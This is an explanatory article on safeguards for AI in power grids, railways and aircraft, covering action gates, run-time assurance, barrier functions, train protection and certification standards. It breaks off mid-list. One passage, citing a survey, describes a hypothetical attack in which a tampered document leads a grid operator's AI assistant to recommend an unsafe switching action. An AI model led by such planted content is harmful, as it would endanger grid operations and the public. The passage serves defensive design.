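# Using AI systems to safeguard other AI systems in transport and energy grids

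## What it means for one AI system to safeguard another

Operators, meaning the companies that run power grids, railways, airlines and vehicle fleets, now use AI systems in their daily work. Engineers often propose a second system to check the first, limit what it can do, or take over when it errs. The first is the guarded system and the second is the safeguard.

Artificial intelligence here mostly means machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that somebody wrote. A safeguard need not use AI, and many of those that seem closest to approval are simple programs without it, largely because a regulator can check a simple program. Few dispute that some safeguard is needed. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is spreading through American infrastructure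 faster than people are learning to contain the risks.

### Advice to staff and direct control

How much a safeguard must do depends first on whether the AI advises people or commands equipment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes this distinction in its guidance. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) lists the levels as Level 1 for assistance to humans, Level 2 for teams of humans and AI, and Level 3 for advanced automation.

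Most AI in grid control rooms gives advice. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's transmission grid, uses an assistant built on language models to review requests to take lines and generators out of service. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes the 2025 pilot, in which staff made the final decisions. The tool has since gone into production and works through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the tool's vendor.

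AI is also used to control grids directly. On 12 June 2026, solar output surged in Xinchang County, eastern China, and power began to flow backwards through the local network. An AI agent ordered hydropower units to halt and changed the operating mode of five lines. The agent had been trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. This account comes from Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026), a state media report that relays the grid company's claims and mentions no safeguard.

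On German railways, a tool named ADA-PMB recommends every minute how to resolve conflicts between trains, but the dispatcher makes the decision and does the safety check, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial of direct control. Between June and September 2025, a converted passenger train made 49 autonomous runs around Hengelo and Enschede with a safety driver but no passengers aboard. An AI model searched the camera images for people, other trains, buffer stops and road vehicles.

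The US Federal Aviation Administration used an AI platform named SMART to monitor a recent test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, Daleo (2026) reported in *Bedford*. The clearest case of AI flying an aircraft, rather than monitoring a flight, is military. In April 2026, an AI agent steered the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments, through 27 intercepts of a crewed jet. The count, reported in El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, comes from Lockheed Martin, which made the infrared sensor that guided the agent.

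"Autonomous" does not always mean AI. In September 2026 a Cessna that the company Joby had converted crossed the United States with no help from its safety pilot. Popular Science's *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight* credits "autonomous programming", which could equally describe conventional autopilot code or machine learning.

In cars, some AI systems advise the driver, such as a camera system that warns when the car is drifting out of its lane. The AI in a driverless taxi controls the car directly, as in Waymo's taxis, which carry paying passengers in several American cities.

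### Why ordinary software testing does not settle the matter

For conventional safety software, engineers specify what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and test each one. A reviewer can find the line of code that applies the brake when the speed passes the limit. With a learned system, engineers cannot complete the first step. Nobody can write out what a person near a track looks like to a camera in every light and weather, so engineers train the system on examples instead. The resulting behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights, which no reviewer can read as rules.

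A system of this sort can cause harm even when no part of it has failed. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to "safety of the intended functionality", a branch of safety engineering that deals with hazards from gaps in the specification and from functions that are not good enough. For example, an obstacle detector with no faults might fail to recognise a person lying down. There is also no agreed way yet to build such a detector for trains. The German research project safe.trAIn reported that AI-based perception had no concrete norms, standards or established development process.

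Rare situations cause a different difficulty, mostly because testing for them takes so many trials. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Even if all 49 Dutch runs had been free of dangerous errors, that would still be compatible with a dangerous error in about 6% of runs. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000, the railway would need some 300,000 clean runs in conditions that resemble real service. The Dutch runs took place mostly in daylight and in dry or mildly wet weather. Simulation can supply the missing runs, but the argument then depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

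Finally, grid conditions change after a model is trained. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026) describes AI models that Chubu Electric Power Grid in Japan trained on one year of historical grid data and has used for voltage control since May 2023. The company developed them because the growth of solar power had made voltages fluctuate more. If solar keeps growing, the models will presumably meet conditions that did not occur in the training year. Retraining on newer data would help, but it can change a model's behaviour even in conditions where the old version passed its tests. Khuhro reports that grid practitioners avoid retraining a model continuously on the live grid for this kind of reason. An operator therefore either keeps a model while the grid becomes less like the conditions it was tested in, or repeats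 the tests after every update.

### Three places for a safeguard

An operator can put a safeguard before deployment, at each action, or around the system over time.

Safeguarding a system before deployment means verifying it through tests, mathematical proofs where possible, and scrutiny of its training. EASA and the company Daedalean published an early report on scrutinizing training, an approach they called "learning assurance", which requires evidence about the data and the learning process as well as the finished software. Operators can also run a system in shadow mode, where it processes live data but its outputs control nothing. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Vehicle Conversion AutomatedTrain* describes a German train on which obstacle detection can run in the background while a qualified driver drives. Shadow mode exposes the system to real conditions at little risk, but it cannot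 show how a situation would have developed had the system been in charge, because the driver's actions determine what the cameras see next.

A safeguard that checks each action acts as a gate, approving or refusing the action before any equipment carries it out. *PowerChain to PowerDAG* presents AI agents that run engineering studies of local electricity grids, with a supervision step that blocks invalid commands before execution. It attributes part of the agents' improved reliability to that step. Because these agents perform calculations and do not switch lines, a command that gets past the check spoils a study rather than causing an outage. Time limits what a gate can do, since a maintenance plan can wait minutes for approval but a steering command may have to go out within a fraction of a second.

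Monitoring over time checks whether the guarded system is still operating in the conditions its developers tested it for. Al-Refai and colleagues cite ISO 21448, an international standard under which developers define those conditions, detect when the system has left them, and then trigger a fallback, which is a simpler controller or a safe state. On the Dutch train, a fault in the perception system triggered full service braking, and the train could not move until conditions had recovered. Aircraft engineers use a related design, run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches control from an unverified complex controller to a simple backup.

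Monitoring over months requires good records. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

### Learned safeguards, simple programs and cybersecurity

A simple program can check safety when it depends on a few measurable quantities, such as speed against a limit or voltage against a permitted band. Engineers can read such a program, test every branch of it and sometimes prove it correct. But a speed check cannot distinguish a child on the track from a plastic bag. That requires a learned safeguard, which has all the same testing difficulties as the system it guards. Real designs often combine the two. On the Dutch train, an AI obstacle detector works with the train's control and protection equipment to stop the train.

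AI that defends a company's software against hackers does a different job. Safety, in the common engineering definition that Al-Refai and colleagues use, is freedom from unacceptable risk, whatever its source, while security is protection against deliberate attack. An AI tool that scans network traffic for intruders provides security. It may even protect operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers and railway signals, but it does not work out whether opening a particular breaker will overload the line next to it.

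A hypothetical case in *SoK*, a survey of AI security in infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), helps to show how a security tool differs from a gate that checks the physical effects of commands. An attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired control-room worker accepts it. A security tool might detect the tampering. The gate could refuse the action even if the tampering went undetected, because it calculates what the switching would do to the grid. It could also refuse if the assistant had made the same mistake without an attacker, when a security tool would have nothing to detect. The gate must itself be secured, because an attacker who can change its code or data can get unsafe commands past it.

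### The arithmetic of a missed error

The benefit of a gate follows from one multiplication:

rate of unsafe actions carried out = rate of unsafe actions proposed × chance that the safeguard misses one

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 commands from the guarded system is unsafe, and that the gate misses 1 unsafe command in 100. Then 1 command in 100,000 is both unsafe and carried out. For a system that issues 500 commands a day, this is one unsafe action about every 200 days, where without the gate there would be one every two days. (These are round numbers for illustration. Functional-safety standards set actual limits on how rarely a safety function may fail.)

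The second factor, the gate's miss rate, is easy to misjudge. It is the chance that the gate misses an error the guarded system actually makes, and these errors may be quite unlike the ones engineers planted to test the gate. If both systems read the same faulty sensor or learned from the same flawed data, the gate will tend to fail when the guarded system does. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If shared faults raise the miss rate to one half, the gate lets through 1 unsafe action in 2,000 commands, or one every four days in the example.

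Even a few shared faults can do damage. Suppose a tenth of the unsafe commands come from a fault that also blinds the gate completely, and the gate misses 1 in 100 of the rest. The overall miss rate is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%, roughly eleven times the test figure. Making the gate ten times better at catching the other errors would only lower this to about 10%. Separate sensors or separate training data would then reduce misses far more than further improvements to the gate.

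The same multiplication applies to people who approve an AI system's advice. Khuhro presents the human reviewer as a second line of defence against events that the AI misses. But Thapa and colleagues list automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, among the ways human control weakens. A reviewer who has seen a thousand good recommendations may well miss more errors than when their miss rate was first measured.

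### False refusals and safe states

A gate's miss rate means little without its rate of false refusals, in which it blocks a safe command, because a gate that refused everything would never miss an unsafe command but would be useless. If the gate in the example also refuses 1 safe command in 100, then out of 1,000 commands it stops about ten safe ones and, nearly always, the one unsafe one. About nine in ten refusals are then mistaken, and staff who notice this will be tempted to override the gate. On the Dutch train, the false alarms came mainly from people standing behind the platform safety line and from trains on the neighbouring track in curves. Braakman and colleagues call such errors conservative, which is fair for a test train, but in regular service each one could slow or stop a train unnecessarily. On a grid, a false refusal can be dangerous if the blocked command would have relieved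 an overloaded line.

When a safeguard refuses an action, it also needs a safe state to put the system in, or a fallback controller that can keep the system safe. How hard this is varies a good deal between industries. A train can usually brake and stand still, although a burning train in a tunnel should keep moving. A car can stop too, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback, whether a simpler controller or a pilot, must be able to fly it.

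A grid cannot be stopped without a blackout, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Holding the last settings works only until conditions change. An older control method could take over, but it would have drawbacks. Fukuzawa and colleagues report that Chubu's earlier method used voltage settings calculated for the most severe conditions, so other equipment had to make most of the adjustments, which risked raising maintenance costs.

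In practice the fallback is often a member of staff. This works only while enough people on duty still know how to do the job by hand, and Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually and leave fewer chances for anyone to step in.

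## Aircraft: a simple backup that takes over from a complex controller

Run-time assurance gives an aircraft a monitor and a backup controller that can keep it flying if its AI controller fails. Both are normally conventional programs without AI, and the method doesn't require proving anything about the AI controller.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis whose committee Sha chaired, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

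### How the handover works

At each control step, many times a second, a Simplex system does the following:

1. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, reads the aircraft's state (its position, speed and attitude) and proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still recover the aircraft after that command.
3. If it could, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
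4. If it could not, the switch sends the backup's command instead. Engineers have verified the backup in advance, which they can do because it has only one job.

A sorting program illustrates the idea. The program uses a fast sorting routine that nobody has verified. After each run, a short check confirms that the list is in order and that no item is missing. If the check fails, or the routine takes too long, a slower routine that has been proven correct sorts the list again. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast routine did. The idea is harder to apply to aircraft, because a bad command moves the aircraft and the backup has to start from wherever that command has left it.

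The main technical guide to these designs is a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. They point out that verification covers only the monitor and the backup, so it gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. Engineers also need not repeat it when they change the main controller, which saves a lot of work if the developers retrain an AI model every few months. But Hobbs and colleagues intend the method to add to confidence in the main controller and warn against using it as a substitute for that confidence.

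### Switching while the backup can still recover

A monitor that waits for a rule to be broken will usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no rule at this moment, from the safe set, the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules forever. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

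A simplified dive shows how to calculate the boundary. Let *z* be the aircraft's height above the ground, *w* its rate of descent, and *a* the rate at which the backup's pull-up reduces the descent. The aircraft loses a height of *w*²/(2*a*) before it levels out, so it can recover only if *z* is at least that large. Engineers write this as a function of the state *x*, here the height and the rate of descent:

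h(x) = 2az − w², and the state is safe if h(x) ≥ 0

Suppose the aircraft is descending at 200 metres per second and the pull-up slows the descent by 40 metres per second every second. The aircraft then needs 500 metres to stop descending. If the backup takes over at 400 metres, the aircraft will hit the ground at about 89 metres per second, even with no delay. If the computer and control surfaces take half a second to respond, the aircraft falls another 100 metres, so the monitor has to trigger at 600 metres. To allow for this delay, the monitor switches to the backup whenever h(x) ≤ ε, where ε is a positive margin.

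A real aircraft also moves forward, banks and flies over hills, so its *h* is too complicated to write in one line. Engineers can compute a safe set in advance, but the methods for doing this scale badly to complex aircraft and tend to produce a set that is too small, so the backup interrupts flights that were in no danger. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight, much as a gate for grid commands can try an action on a network model. The simulated path must obey every rule for some period *T* and end in a state that engineers already know to be safe. An aeroplane cannot hover, so its safe state might be a circle it can fly indefinitely. But the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

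Either way, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the aircraft is. If ice or damage reduced the pull-up in the example from 40 to 32 metres per second every second, the aircraft would need 625 metres, and a monitor set to 600 metres would trigger too late even with no delay. Engineers can allow for a range of possible pull-ups, but the monitor would then trigger earlier on every healthy aircraft.

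Designers must also choose when to return control to the main controller. Some designs do so as soon as the aircraft is back in the safe set, but control can then switch back and forth if the main controller keeps repeating the same mistake. Others keep the backup in charge until a further condition is met.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole command. A control barrier function is a less disruptive alternative, because it leads to the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe. It uses the same kind of function *h*, with h(x) ≥ 0 for safe states, and adds a limit on how fast *h* may fall:

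dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

Here α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. When *h* is large, the aircraft is far from danger and *h* may decrease quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the maximum rate at which it may decrease also approaches zero. At worst *h* decays as h(0)e^(−αt), which never becomes negative, so an aircraft that starts in the safe set stays there.

At each control step, the safeguard takes the command that the AI proposes, *u*_AI, and solves a small optimisation problem:

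find the *u* that minimises ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x) and to the limits of the controls

If the AI's command meets the condition, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the aircraft gets the nearest command that does. In the usual equations of motion, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so finding the nearest command is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very fast.

In the dive, let *u* be the pull-up that the aircraft actually performs, up to the maximum of *a*. The height changes at the rate −*w* and the descent at the rate −*u*, so dh/dt = −2aw + 2wu. The condition then becomes:

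u ≥ a − αh(x)/(2w)

If α is 0.2 per second and the aircraft is descending at 200 metres per second, the formula requires no pull-up at 1,500 metres. If the aircraft is still descending at that speed at 1,000 metres, the formula requires half the maximum pull-up, and at 500 metres it requires the full 40 metres per second squared. Simplex would do nothing until about 600 metres and then pull up as hard as possible. With α = 1, the barrier function would not intervene until 700 metres. Engineers can therefore choose between an earlier, gentler pull-up and a later, harder one by changing α.

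A suitable *h* is hard to find. Height alone does not work, because its rate of change at a given instant depends on the current descent and not on the current command, which leaves the optimisation nothing to adjust. If *h* overestimates how well the aircraft can pull up, the optimisation will require a command near the ground that the controls cannot deliver. One remedy is the backup control barrier function, which builds the safe set from a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft is known to be able to fly. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a closed-form solution for such functions, so the flight computer can evaluate a formula instead of running an optimisation. The paper also cites earlier work that applied barrier functions to collision avoidance for fixed-wing aircraft.

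### A fielded example that guards a pilot

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to introduce run-time assurance.

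Auto GCAS takes over from a human pilot and is not itself AI. ASTM's industry standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example and classes the pilot as the "unassured function". A licence is evidence of skill, but in rare cases a licensed pilot is disoriented or unconscious.

The system combines satellite positioning with a stored terrain map, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin. It compares the aircraft's projected path with the ground and, if it predicts a collision, starts the recovery at the last instant. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override the manoeuvre, a Lockheed manager explained in a sponsored Defense One article, *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s Seven Years Ahead*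 (2020). In the version ASTM describes, the pilot regains control once the aircraft's path is clear of nearby terrain.

The late trigger reduces nuisance recoveries. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up every time they approached a ridge would disrupt their missions and tempt them to switch it off. But a late trigger leaves little room for error in the position, the map or the predicted manoeuvre. A terrain map does not show other aircraft, so the laboratory built a separate system for those. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes how the two systems combine into one.

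Auto GCAS has a good record. The 2020 article credited it with saving ten pilots in nine F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the total since September 2014 at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These are the developers' own counts, and each "save" depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, though that is hardly in doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents is weaker, because the laboratory doesn't explain how it got the figure. None of these pages reports how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily.

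The F-16 record shows that automatic recovery can work in service, but it provides little evidence of how often recovery would fail with an AI controller. Pilots rarely fly a working aircraft into the ground, so Auto GCAS seldom has to act. A badly trained AI might approach the limit every day, and from attitudes that no pilot would choose. A backup with the same miss rate would then allow far more crashes.

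### Neural networks for ACAS Xu

Run-time assurance leaves the AI itself unverified. Researchers have also tried to prove facts about neural networks directly. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft whether to turn, and how sharply, when another aircraft comes near, so its neural-network version is a learned safeguard.

The original uses tables rather than AI in this sense. Its developers calculated a score for each possible piece of advice in a vast number of encounters. The resulting tables take up about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for the certified computers on an aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the tables in about 3 megabytes. This created a new problem, because the networks also give answers between the points in the tables, and nobody could inspect all of those answers.

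Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked these networks mathematically. Each unit in such a network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which units have positive inputs reduces the whole network to linear equations, which are easy to solve. With 300 units per network, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex starts from the simplex method, a standard method for linear problems that is unrelated to Sha's architecture, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

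The tool proved several properties over whole ranges of inputs. For example, it proved that the networks it checked never report "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For another property, it found an input for which a network gave advice that the researchers had ruled out. Random testing could easily have missed that input.

These proofs did not show that aircraft following the advice would stay apart. Each property concerned one piece of advice for one set of inputs, and the proofs assumed those inputs were correct, although in flight they come from imperfect sensors. The researchers also did not prove that the networks agree with the tables everywhere. They chose which properties to check, so an error that nobody thought to describe could have remained.

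In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) examined how an encounter between two aircraft develops. They calculated bounds on a network's advice, then worked out every path the aircraft could follow under it. For networks inspired by the ACAS X family, they proved that the aircraft would not collide if both moved within set limits. When they loosened those limits, unsafe encounters became possible. Researchers still use the ACAS Xu networks to compare verification tools, but the 2020 industry standard for ACAS Xu kept lookup tables instead of networks.

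Regulators have since begun with a network that has a much more modest job. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. As with ACAS Xu, a compact network replaces a heavier computation. Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the airworthiness rules. They chose this function because the stakes are low. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety, and this function is at level D. A pilot can ignore a poor altitude recommendation but may have no time to correct an error in collision avoidance.

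### What the standards ask of the AI and of its monitor

F3269 places few requirements on the learned component. Its "complex function" can be any software or hardware that has not gone through the accepted aviation design process, and ASTM gives machine learning as an example. The standard advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor design. Its binding requirements cover the parts around the AI: an input manager that checks incoming data, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Designers must develop these parts as rigorously as the aircraft's safety assessment requires. They must also set bounds that the aircraft may never cross, place a trigger threshold inside those bounds, and account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard also recommends that designs have an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent rapid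 switching back and forth.

Designers must also work out the conditions that the safeguard covers:

coverage = (conditions in which some monitor detects the problem) ∩ (conditions in which some recovery function can deal with it)

The symbol ∩ means that both must hold. If a monitor can detect stalls and approaching terrain, but the backup can only pull up to avoid terrain, the system does not cover stalls. The designer must ensure that the aircraft uses the system only within its coverage.

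The rule on data is probably the hardest for AI to meet. The recovery function may accept only data that the input manager has validated, and the monitor also works from validated data. Height and speed readings from conventional instruments can be validated fairly easily. A camera system that uses a neural network to spot other aircraft is unassured, so a designer would have to check its output another way, for instance against radar. F3269 therefore suits hazards that ordinary sensors can measure. It was written with unmanned aircraft in mind, when no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. ASTM's catalogue lists the 2021 edition as active.

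ARP6983, a joint standard from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (which numbers it ED-324), takes the opposite approach and concerns the development of the learned component itself. Existing standards often measure testing by how much of the code the tests have run. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this measure is useless for a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%. The new standard is meant to fill this gap. It would change little for a conventionally programmed monitor, which existing software standards already cover, but a learned monitor would presumably have to go through the same process as any other learned component.

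Work on the standard has been slow. The joint committee dates from 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, listed 31 December 2026. It is unclear whether the committee met the earlier date.

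EASA's guidance also concentrates on the learned component. Under learning assurance, developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model can handle inputs it did not see in training. They must document where the data came from, test on independent datasets and put numerical bounds on how well the model generalises. They must also show that the trained model behaves the same way after it is moved to the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only systems trained offline on labelled examples, with no learned part at level A or B. A manufacturer also cannot claim a lower level for a learned part just because it is part of a larger system.

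A monitor that is the last protection against a crash would normally carry one of the two highest levels, so under these initial limits it could not be built with machine learning. A conventional monitor could fill that role, and EASA is exploring run-time monitors as one way for manufacturers to show compliance. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds that an AI tool aviation companies use in their work might not need its own approval if something independent fully verifies its outputs. The agency also wants companies to monitor performance after deployment, including whether incoming data have drifted from the training data.

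This guidance is still changing. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, which earlier issues had largely left out, and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The concept paper is non-binding guidance. EASA began a separate process for binding rules in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

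Even once the objectives are final, developers may struggle to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA states what developers must achieve but has no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. A company building a learned flight controller today can follow F3269 in some detail for the monitor and backup, but has to work out much of the evidence for the network case by case with its regulator.

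## Railways: train protection around AI driving and obstacle detection

Railways have let software drive trains for years because a separate system stops the train if the software drives it too fast or too far. Engineers call the driving software automatic train operation (ATO) and the separate system train protection. Europe's standard train protection system is the European Train Control System (ETCS). ATO and train protection are both normally conventional software, although ATO could in principle be AI.

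The rail industry uses grades of automation (GoA) from 0 to 4. At GoA 2, the train runs automatically between stops, while a driver starts it and operates the doors (Fraunhofer IKS, *Safe.trAIn*). GoA 3 replaces the driver with an attendant, and GoA 4 has no staff on board. Metros have run without drivers for more than ten years, but only on closed-off lines. On open lines, automatic train operation (ATO) runs under the European Train Control System (ETCS) on London's Thameslink route and on a Rio Tinto railway in Australia (Zeller 2025, *safe.trAIn*, conference keynote).

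### How ETCS limits the driving software

The signalling sends each train a movement authority, which states how far the train may go and how fast. The ETCS computer on board measures the train's speed and position and keeps calculating the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If the brakes slow the train at a constant rate *a* and the stopping point is a distance *d* ahead, that speed is:

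v = √(2ad)

With braking of 0.7 metres per second squared and 500 metres left to stop, the speed limit is about 26 metres per second, or 95 km/h. At 250 metres, it is 67 km/h. If the train exceeds the limit, ETCS applies the brakes regardless of what the driving software commands. The real limit is somewhat lower because brakes take time to act. For example, a two-second delay lowers the 95 km/h limit to about 90 km/h. ETCS also has to allow for gradients and errors in the measured position.

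Suppose a railway replaced its ATO with a neural network trained to save energy, and the network accelerated towards a red signal. ETCS would stop the train as it would stop one with a careless driver, because it checks only the train's movement. As with run-time assurance in aircraft, the railway could rule out speeding or running past the end of the train's movement authority without proving anything about the network, provided that ETCS has correct data about the brakes, the track and the train's position. Within those limits, the network could still overshoot platforms or brake so harshly that passengers fall.

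### What train protection cannot see

ETCS has no information about a person, a fallen tree or a landslide on the track. In Germany, operating rules require the driver to watch the line, the signals, the level crossings and the overhead wires for anything that could endanger the train. Without a driver, a system with cameras or similar sensors has to do this.

The braking formula also applies to obstacles, with *d* now the distance at which the system detects them. The German project safe.trAIn required a detection range of 600 metres, according to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*. With the same brakes and no delay, a train travelling at up to 104 km/h could stop within that distance. A train at 160 km/h would need about 1,400 metres, and one at 40 km/h about 90.

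Detecting an object is only part of the driver's task. *Beyond object identification* (2024) gives the example of a train entering a station, where the driver has to judge whether a potential obstacle is likely to become a real one. The braking distance is usually too long for the driver to wait and see. The Dutch test train's false alarms about people on platforms were errors in this judgment.

On lines without ETCS, the software also has to read the signals. Alstom, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and TU Berlin developed and tested such a system in the ARTE project. *Hochautomatisierte Zugsteuerung für Bahnstrecken ohne ETCS* (2025) describes the system as a way to keep services running on understaffed branch lines.

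Conventional checks can catch some errors in a learned signal detector. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024) tested two in simulation. A "safety shield" was given the signal positions and stopped the train if the detector found no signal at one of them. A separate checker could reject individual detections. Without either check, 100% of runs were safe, but only because the detector kept reporting stop signals that were not there and the train made no progress. With the shield, the train made progress, and 63% to 83% of runs were safe, depending on how the checker was used. Some missed detections still let the train run past a signal. The detector was a custom model that made many errors, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a commercial product would perform.

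### safe.trAIn: a learned obstacle detector for regional trains

Safe.trAIn tried to work out how a learned obstacle detector could win approval for a driverless regional train. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, and RAILTARGET reported at the project's launch that it had 17 partners and a budget of about €23 million. Siemens led the consortium, which included two Fraunhofer institutes, the German standards organisations DIN and VDE, and three TÜV companies, which inspect and assess technical systems. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, explains that the project aimed to produce a prototype and a concept for the safety argument, not a finished product or a complete proof.

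The detector had to find people on the track and large objects that could injure passengers in a collision. Because a regional train rarely meets a dangerous obstacle, the project measured safety by the chance of missing one when it appears:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall, where recall = obstacles detected / all obstacles present

The project's safety experts derived a target miss rate of 1% from a risk analysis. This matches the driver error rate that Hinzen estimated in Aachen in 1993. By the 3/*n* rule for failure-free trials, about 300 independent encounters without a miss would support this figure with 95% confidence. That number is manageable, but 300 camera frames of the same person would not count as 300 independent encounters.

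The architecture combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance by laser. Some detectors use AI and others do not, and a fusion program merges their results. The program can require several sensors to agree or accept a detection from any one of them. If two detectors each miss 10% of people and their misses are independent, letting either one trigger the brakes lowers the miss rate to 1%, but the train also stops for the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree makes false alarms rare but raises the miss rate to 19%. Meller and colleagues combined the two rules to balance safety against unnecessary stops.

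Several monitors check the system as it runs. One checks the fusion program's output against fixed conditions, and another checks that the list of objects is plausible and consistent over time. Fraunhofer IKS also developed PROWL, a learned monitor for objects outside the conditions the detector was designed for. PROWL uses a large pretrained vision model to extract typical visual features of each expected kind of object, stores them, and flags anything in the image that matches none of them. In Zeller's examples, it flagged a shopping cart and a signal box.

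PROWL can flag unfamiliar but harmless objects, such as a signal box beside the track, so a train that braked for every flagged object would often stop unnecessarily. It also flags expected objects when their important features are not visible, which is cautious but adds false alarms. Because PROWL works from images, a dirty lens could cause both it and the camera-based detector to fail.

The partners trained the detectors on OSDaR23, a public set of railway sensor data, and on recordings from earlier Siemens projects. For testing, Siemens Mobility drove a vehicle fitted with sensors towards dummies of people and cars on a railway site in Berlin-Spandau. Another partner generated synthetic images because test runs on a working railway are expensive and hard to arrange. The partners ran the detectors on both kinds of data in a "virtual test field".

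### The assurance case and its gaps

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Safe.trAIn assurance case uses five kinds of evidence: the development process, the redundant detectors, an understanding of why the system produces its outputs, tests, and monitoring during operation.

To find what could go wrong with the AI itself, the project used a method from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024). The project listed 22 concerns, such as inaccurate labels in the training data. For each one, engineers break it down for the specific train, write checkable requirements, and collect evidence that the system meets them. People and automatic checks both inspected the labels, which mark where a person is in each image. Setting the pass mark often takes expert judgement, because nobody can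 calculate exactly how much a given rate of label errors reduces the train's safety.

The project could not show that it had dealt with four of the concerns, as Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*:

- **Synthetic data:** the partners could not show that the gap between synthetic and real images was small enough.
- **Corner cases:** they lacked a method for finding the rare situations in which the detector is unreliable.
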